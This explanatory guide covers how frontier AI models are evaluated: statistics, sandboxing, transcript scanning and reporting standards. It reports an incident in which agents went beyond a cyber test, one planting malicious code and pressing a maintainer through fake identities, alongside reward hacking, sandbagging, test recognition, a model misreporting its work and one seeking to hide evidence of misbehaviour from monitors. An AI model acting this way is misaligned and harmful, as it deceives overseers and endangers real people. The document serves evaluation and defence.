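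This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> would give 83% here and is too low on average.

An evaluator cannot convert an average pass@1 into pass@5 without knowing how the successes are spread over the tasks. A model with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%. If another model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both its scores are 50%. A developer's pass@5 of 80% and an outside evaluator's pass@1 of 50% could therefore come from the same model performing equally well, or from two different models. If the developer publishes the number of successes and trials for each task, the evaluator can calculate the developer's pass@1 and compare it with their own.

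The International Network advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they want to measure. Pass@*k* suits a danger that someone could bring about by trying repeatedly, provided they can recognise a success. A business may instead need the model to succeed every time. A model with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

### Planning and starting a run

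An evaluator can use these calculations to decide in advance how large a run has to be. Researchers call this power analysis, and often aim for an 80% chance of detecting the gap that interests them. That requires a standard error no larger than the gap divided by about 2.8. If two runs disagree about as often as in the worked example, detecting a 6-point gap takes about 300 tasks with a paired comparison and about 720 with separate samples.

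Some evaluators lack the resources to run 300 tasks. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) summarises advice for them from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The institute advises them to ask first what decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then use light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For example, they don't need to run that many tasks to detect a 6-point gap if it wouldn't change anyone's decision.

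The evaluator then writes down its plan, which is called preregistration. In the International Network's version, the team reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report of its results before connecting the model. The plan should fix the tasks, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the main comparison. Without a plan, an evaluator could compare two equally good models on five unrelated benchmarks and report only the statistically significant differences. At the usual 5% significance threshold, it would find at least one such difference 23% of the time.

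The plan also needs a rule for when to repeat trials. Provider errors and broken tools justify a repeat, but the evaluator has to repeat every affected trial, including those the model passed. Repeating only the failed trials inflates the score. A model with a 50% success rate would reach 75% if the evaluator repeated each failed trial once.

A small run should come before the full one, to check that the tasks work, the scores look plausible and the software is saving its logs. The International Network suggests alternating small debugging runs with larger validation runs until the setup is stable. It also recommends labelling every log as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody mixes a trial result into the reported score.

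The evaluation code needs version numbers. In the common scheme, a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 marks a significant change in the design, 1.1.0 an addition or adjustment, and 1.0.1 a bug fix. Readers then know not to compare scores from versions 1.0.0 and 2.0.0 without checking what changed. Common software makes the code easier for others to read and run. Inspect, AISI's free framework, and Moonshot, a similar one, handle the connection to the model, errors and logging. Without such a framework, each evaluator writes this code for itself and makes its own mistakes. However, if two organisations both use Inspect, a bug in it could affect them in the same way and make their results agree.

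### Isolating the test: the July 2026 incident

Each trial should start in a fresh environment, without files, accounts or notes from earlier attempts. Otherwise one trial can influence the next, and the standard error will be wrong. Isolation also keeps the model from finding answers online or affecting anything outside the test. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that separates them from the rest of the computer. A sandbox with an open internet connection gives only part of this protection, as a test at AISI showed in July 2026.

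AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing an established cyber range with a new one. In each run, the agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common among evaluators, but customers do not get the models in this configuration.

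In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their tasks and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that the model was still applying pressure when it ran out of tokens. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

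The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general-purpose security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Such a system could have caught the behaviour up to three days earlier.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the sandbox. It had set some rules for the challenge but hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's scope. The fault can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some behaved the same way with correct instructions. But it also spoils the measurement, because failure on a task that seems impossible within the rules is weak evidence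 about ability. Someone might have found the fault in a small trial run by trying to solve the task exactly as the prompt described it.

The incident also made the runs hard to interpret statistically. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Some runs were therefore not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

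The five models besides Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions in 44 runs, but this is limited evidence about any one model because each had only about nine runs on average. A model that acted this way in 28% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not doing so in nine independent runs.

### What the replays found

AISI later tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that compaction had produced just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A second AI system, which had no internet access, invented the responses to the model's actions, so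 nothing reached the outside world.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial the researchers observed with all 16 additions, even though it usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 31%. If the true rate were 12%, an evaluator would need 24 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

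Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also built a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios and found the same kind of attack in models besides Mythos 5. Prompt instructions and correct answers about the rules are therefore poor substitutes for a network that blocks harmful actions.

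Replacing the live internet with a simulation makes a test safer, but an unconvincing simulation may make a dangerous model look harmless. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5, the one model in the comparison that did not attack, may have behaved well partly because it knew it might be in a test.

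### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and environments. It could then resume most of its work. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and staff who want it have to justify it. AISI also promised more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Later in October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

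According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for tests in which agents have tools, logins or network access. It tells evaluators to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse these, limit the agent's permissions, issue logins that expire quickly, and practise an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's safeguards.

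An evaluator also has to check that a closed environment really is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were meant to be offline. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. Trying to reach an outside website from each test machine before the run could have revealed such a fault.

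New network limits make older results harder to use as baselines. If an agent could download a tool in June and can't in October, its score may fall for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI could retest the old models. It could also supply the permitted tools inside the sandbox and test a few of those models to check that their scores stay about the same.

### Logs and repetition by a second organisation

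AISI could replay the Mythos 5 run only because it had a detailed record of it; an average score would not have been enough. The International Network recommends keeping everything the model received and produced, its interactions with the environment, and the grader's reasoning if another model did the grading. Evaluators can search these logs for cheating and setup mistakes.

Evaluators can also search old logs for behaviour that nobody had thought to look for when the test took place. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, with almost four million messages, for similar behaviour. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own and found three of its four incidents. The search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident,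 from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

To repeat an evaluation, a second organisation needs access to the same checkpoint and all the settings that a matched comparison requires. It also needs the evaluation code and a copy of the virtual machine or container, with its installed software and network rules. If it has the outcome of every trial in the original run, it can compare the two runs task by task.

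The second organisation can check the grading if it has only the saved outputs and the scorer, but it can't check whether the model would do as well again. With all of this material, it can repeat the whole run and calculate whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. If it has to rebuild the environment from a written description, a different score may only mean that it built a different environment.

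A test on the live internet is especially hard to repeat because websites change and people respond differently each time. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, have also removed what the agents left behind. METR is independently reviewing the incident, and AISI's researchers are sharing the transcripts with it. METR can use them to check AISI's and Anthropic's accounts of what the model did, but nobody can run the original test again.

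## Checking that a score means what it says

A test with matched settings, a good harness and plenty of trials can still give a misleading score. The model may have passed a task by copying the answer, or failed it because a file was missing, but the scorer records only a pass or a fail. OpenAI names five such problems and wants evaluators to check samples for them every time they run a test.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How evaluators find it | What they can do with affected trials |
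|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: getting credit through a shortcut | Too high | Reading the records of successful trials | Count them as failures, or publish the score under more than one rule |
| Refusals | Too low, in a test of ability | Looking for declined or abandoned work | Report how many there were; repeat them with a helpful-only model or a reworded prompt |
| Contamination: tasks or answers that the model has seen or can look up | Too high | Checking what the model knows before it starts, and what it looked up | Drop the leaked tasks for every model |
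| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Inspecting tasks that nearly every model fails | Repair or drop the task for every model |
| Sandbagging: deliberate underperformance | Too low | Giving the model a reason to fail and comparing scores | Treat the score as a lower bound |

The same event can belong in more than one row. Some programming tasks leave the project's later history on the machine, including the fix the agent is supposed to write. OpenAI classes such a task as broken. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent's use of that history as reward hacking. Two reports on the same trials could therefore give different counts of broken tasks and of reward hacking.

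### How review halved GPT-5.4's time horizon

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can inflate a result. To estimate a time horizon, METR normally runs six trials of each task, about 1,000 in all. AI models and keyword searches then flag trials that may contain a shortcut, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers check the flagged trials and decide which to rescore. METR fits the curve that gives the time horizon only after this review.

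GPT-5.4's successes initially put its time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The reviewers found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR removed them. Horizons were doubling every 4.3 months, so the first estimate would have placed the model almost five months too far along the trend.

The correction is so large because few of METR's tasks take a person eight hours or more. These tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50% for a strong model, so rescoring a handful of trials can move that point a long way. The 6-hour figure may be somewhat too low, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it.

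Suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three trials, succeeds by cheating in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those trials. If the shortcut had been closed, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all four of the trials in which it cheated, so its honest success rate lies between 30% and 70%. Discarding those trials assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the other six, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

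In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating trials | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
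|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the trials left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this part of the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

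### Who decides what counts as cheating

The evaluator usually decides whether a trial counts as cheating. METR counts a trial as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. Whether a strategy is disallowed depends on how clear the task's rules are. METR also believes the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the count doesn't depend only on the model.

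The security company Gray Swan uses a broader definition in the tracker it launched in December. The definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB item that another team was still using. METR's definition might not cover this, because the agent didn't exploit a bug and may not have broken a stated rule. Gray Swan's rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers can compare these rates with each other, but not with METR's counts.

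Some people object to disqualifying shortcuts at all, arguing that an agent that gets the result by an unforeseen route has shown ability, and that in ordinary use the result is what matters. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is meant to predict performance elsewhere, and a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test will not exist elsewhere. Their argument is convincing when an agent reads the answer from a hidden file, but less so for hacking exercises, where finding an unintended way in may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator of hacking ability could reasonably let an agent exploit an unexpected flaw in the target computer but not one in the scoring program.

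Two evaluators can reasonably disagree on such cases, but their scores are comparable only if they apply the same rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An evaluator who counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success and took the other models' horizons from METR would rank GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

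Evaluators also have to search equally hard for cheating if their scores are to be comparable. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks honestly and another 20% by cheating. An evaluator who catches every case reports 50%, while one who applies the same rule but catches only half reports 60%. A developer may publish a score without checking for cheating, so a careful outside evaluator can get a lower score for the same model in the same settings. If both publish a label for each trial, either can recalculate the other's score.

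Cheating does not always inflate a score. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to check first how often it occurs in successful and failed trials. If nearly all of it occurs in failed trials, it is evidence about the model's conduct but hardly affects the estimate of its ability.

### Refusals, leaks and broken tasks

A scorer records a failure whether an agent refuses openly or stops working without explanation. Leaving these trials out is a poor solution in tests of dangerous ability, because models tend to refuse the most harmful tasks, and the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. Using a helpful-only model avoids most of the problem. An evaluator without one can reword the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this in tests of a model's upper limit, provided the evaluator records each change and its effect.

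Contamination is easiest to prove when it happens during the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs, and web-browsing agents that went to the page hosting the benchmark's own data. These visits appear in the log, so the evaluator can disqualify the trials and block the sites. But the log doesn't show whether a model memorised answers in training. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The evaluator can also compare scores on old public tasks and new private ones. A lower score on the new tasks suggests memorisation only if they are no harder, which the evaluator can test with a model trained before the public tasks appeared.

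Broken tasks can make a benchmark much less useful. τ-Bench Airline tests AI customer-service agents on 50 tasks. Each agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents completed less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. They gave AI judges the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

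A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five trials from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

Nearly all of that rise comes from removing the flawed tasks, which halved the denominator. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks corresponds to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 corresponds to 10, so the agents had almost never passed the flawed tasks consistently. The higher score is a better estimate only if the removed tasks were faulty. A fair but very hard task would also have a low success rate, and removing it would inflate every agent's score. The manual checks guard against this. Kirgis and colleagues also later learned that another research team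 had already reported many of the same faults.

Scoring faults can affect experienced evaluators too. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in HCAST, one of the task collections behind METR's time horizons, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite studies in which tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. Such errors may come from the model or from a badly built environment, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

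### Testing for deliberate underperformance

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a high score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by indicating to it that high scores might block its release or lead to unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. In one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo compared its behaviour with its behaviour in a condition without that incentive.

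GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on the task that gave it an incentive to stay below 50%. But when Apollo reviewed the reasoning traces from that task, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. So the threat of consequences probably led the model to recognise the test.

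The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in these tests. The samples with visible signs of awareness can't fully explain it. Even if every wrong answer had come from the 48% of samples without such signs, the model would still have been right in about 99.2% of them (1 − 0.4/48). But the model may have been aware in some of those samples without saying so, as Mythos Preview was.

It is still uncertain what GPT-5.5 would do if it saw a real reason to underperform and no sign of a test. Apollo's test also used questions that had known answers and were easy for the model. An evaluator measuring the limit of a new model's hacking ability doesn't know in advance which tasks the model can do, and could mistake deliberate failure for inability.

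Tests of this kind have caught sandbagging before. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. OpenAI's o3 once reasoned in its trace that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. Later models may hide their reasons more carefully than these two did, or have more cause to suspect a test.

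Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always help a model. Forkast reports on a later Apollo sandbagging test, apparently of GPT-5.6, in which the model tried to work out which behaviour was being measured. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong. The mistaken guess then distorted its score in a direction the evaluator would have had trouble predicting.

### Reading transcripts with people and scanners

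Most of these checks depend on transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did. A person can read a few dozen, but not the thousand that one time-horizon evaluation produces. Evaluators therefore use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a pattern. Some look for fixed phrases, and others use an AI model to judge each transcript against written criteria.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR, set out a common method in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They recommend starting with transcripts likely to reveal a problem. A success in very few steps may involve a shortcut. If a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, an easy task may be broken. A trial that ends at its token limit may have had too small a budget.

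The researchers' worked example began with hacking exercises on which models scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the transcripts and found that agents were declining steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase them in many ways. The researchers then wrote instructions for an AI scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They had it read whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Early versions of the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers explained its job more clearly, which fixed the problem.

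To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's labels, and the evaluator compares the two sets. Precision (*P*) is the share of the scanner's flags that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is high only if both are high. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred, and chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time.

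These figures probably overstate how well scanners work in general. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the labels. After reviewing the results, the researchers also widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it is unsolvable. Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on transcripts that played no part in refining the criteria. The wider definition could also cause new errors, because an agent that says a task is unsolvable may be right.

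Rare behaviour is harder to handle because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trials contain cheating, and a scanner catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the other 990. Only 9 of its 29 flags are right. Human reviewers can discard the 20 false alarms, but they won't find the missed case unless they also read transcripts the scanner didn't flag. If they read 300 of these at random and find no cheating, the rate among unflagged trials is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time.

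Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues have them cite the relevant passage. They lose track of details in long records, and they may favour text from the model they are built on or a similar one. An evaluator can compare scanners built on different developers' models and have people read the cases where the scanners disagree. An evaluator who replaces the model inside a scanner needs to validate the scanner again.

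Critics of log analysis say that the scanner itself then needs evaluating, and that the money might be better spent on more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that reading a few logs closely often reveals more than extra runs do. The GPT-5.4 case supports them, because more trials would have given a more precise estimate of the same inflated figure. Some of the authors work at Apollo, Transluce and Meridian Labs, which make log-analysis software, so they have an interest in its wider use.

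Transcripts can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in their scores. On the valid τ-Bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score. But in tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### Models that recognise the test

In a November METR report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models' growing skill at recognising tests adds to the difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published the same month, peralice (2026) measured the effect on cheating in a task built to tempt the model into a shortcut. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part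 of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

The experiment took only a couple of days and tested one added line in one environment, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But an evaluator whose setup shows the model that it is being tested could miss most of the model's cheating. Even a trivial detail can reveal the test. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

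Fable 5.2's account of its work also nearly misled a human reader. The model's cheating rate was close to zero in most of the environments that peralice tried. The few trials the AI grader flagged looked like false alarms at first, because the model's account seemed honest, but a closer reading showed that it had misstated the numbers in its own code. Reviewers need to compare what a model reports with the files it changed and the commands it ran.

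System cards do not yet show how much this awareness matters. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examine transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The system card gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Outside evaluators could estimate this without access to the model's internal states by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, as the Fable experiment did.

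Some of the five problems will become harder to detect than others. An agent that reads a hidden answer file or visits a page of solutions leaves evidence in the environment's logs, whatever it writes about its intentions. People can check a suspected broken task by trying to solve it. Sandbagging may leave no evidence except a wrong answer, so detecting it depends much more on reasoning traces and on tests the model doesn't recognise.

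A falling rate of detected misconduct is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. It said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are becoming more honest or just better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

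## What an evaluation report must disclose

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. The older o1 had the same score, so o3 seemed no better at this. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format had reached a ceiling, which hid the gain. OpenAI had named the format in its report but hadn't explained how it could affect the result. At the time, SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder format.

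### Judging a result and repeating it

An evaluation report must state what question the evaluation was meant to answer, what it tested, how uncertain the score is, and what a high or low score would mean, so that readers can judge the result. It must also include the exact prompts, tasks, code and settings so that another evaluator can repeat the evaluation.

A report can give enough detail to reproduce its scores without giving enough to interpret them. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Someone with all the code could have reproduced the scores without learning whether they were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version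 of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model.

Readers can also judge a result that no outsider could repeat. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and that the results therefore don't apply where safeguards are on, as in public products. That disclosure is more useful to most readers than a copy of the test network would be.

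Even the date of a test can matter. SecureBio's BioTIER uses 542 biology prompts to measure whether a model refuses hazardous requests and answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Without a date, a reader couldn't tell whether either score still applied.

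### Three reporting schemes

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. There appears to be no later version.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it completely. For example, a confidence interval meets the minimum for uncertainty, but full credit also requires the number of runs. The information must all be in one document, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. A badly designed test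 could still get full marks if it is fully described, because the points measure only the quality of the reporting.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's account of one test of o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but its account of another met only 8 of 22. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three developers gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

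OpenAI's May 2026 list is shorter and suits agents better. It covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, elicitation, and checks for problems such as reward hacking. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). The institute considers its proposals consistent with the draft guidance on automated benchmarks for which the US CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026.

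| | STREAM | OpenAI's list | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | Mostly evaluators and policy researchers | A developer | A government institute |
| Scope | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Frontier models, particularly agents | Language models and systems built on them |
| Tasks | At least one example with an answer, redacted if necessary | Enough detail to show which skills the test covers | As much detail as is safe |
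| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar, and number of runs | Not listed | Confidence interval in almost every case |
| Comparison | Human performance, or a reason for using something else | Not listed | Other models' results |
| Budget | Limits such as time or tokens | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | No separate item |
| Reward hacking and evaluation awareness | Not listed | How the evaluator checked, and the effect on the score | No separate item |
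| Ties to the developer | Only the developer's part in making the test | Not listed | Any potential conflict of interest |

Each scheme allows an important omission. An evaluator could meet all 28 STREAM criteria without mentioning that the model cheated, although cheating raised GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from 11 hours to over 270. An evaluator could follow OpenAI's list without reporting a margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

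The schemes differ most over what an evaluator may leave out. OpenAI makes its whole list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover commercial secrets as well as dangerous information. The Canadian institute defaults to openness and names three kinds of material to consider withholding: dangerous datasets, attack methods, and test questions that could leak into training data. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit sensitive details without losing points, but only if an independent party has seen those details and the report includes that party's statement about them. This rule protects the reader most, because developers can't use it to omit details unless an outsider checks them. It also takes time and requires a suitable body willing to do the work.

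### Withholding details without hiding a weak test

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some material. A set of questions and model answers about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a full account of a successful jailbreak would show others how to repeat it. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian institute therefore recommends keeping some questions private. The private share has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

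But keeping questions secret can hide a poor test. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts, so they couldn't interpret the score.

A redacted example would have helped. McCaslin and colleagues invented one in which the question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see that a good answer needs four protocol steps totaling about 600 words, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. An evaluator can also safely state how many questions there are, who wrote them, whether other experts checked the answer key and how often graders disagreed.

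A trusted outsider can examine original material that a developer withholds from its report. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI withheld four scenarios about novel biological threats but wrote that it had shared them with "select trusted third parties". The card doesn't name these parties or include a statement from them. Readers therefore know that outsiders saw the scenarios, but not whether those outsiders found them realistic.

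### What the developer may change

OpenAI reviews evaluators' drafts for confidential information, which, according to contract excerpts it has published, includes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produces by using them. An evaluator's own scores are therefore confidential before the model is released. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the public version, so an evaluator may be able to repeat a test after release and publish that result. But versions without safeguards are not normally made public, and results from them may still need OpenAI's approval.

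A developer can reasonably correct the name of a checkpoint, remove details of the model's design, or ask the evaluator to withhold an attack from publication until there is a fix. The evaluator should keep control of the conclusions and state in the report what the developer was allowed to change.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it still considered the work an excellent step forward.

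This right matters even if a developer never uses it, because a favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### Two accounts of the same evaluation

METR published its account of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI summarised it in the system card on 9 July. Both accounts report an unusual amount of detected cheating and explain that METR didn't consider the time horizon a robust measurement. But OpenAI left out all three of METR's estimates, so a reader of the card can't see how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating.

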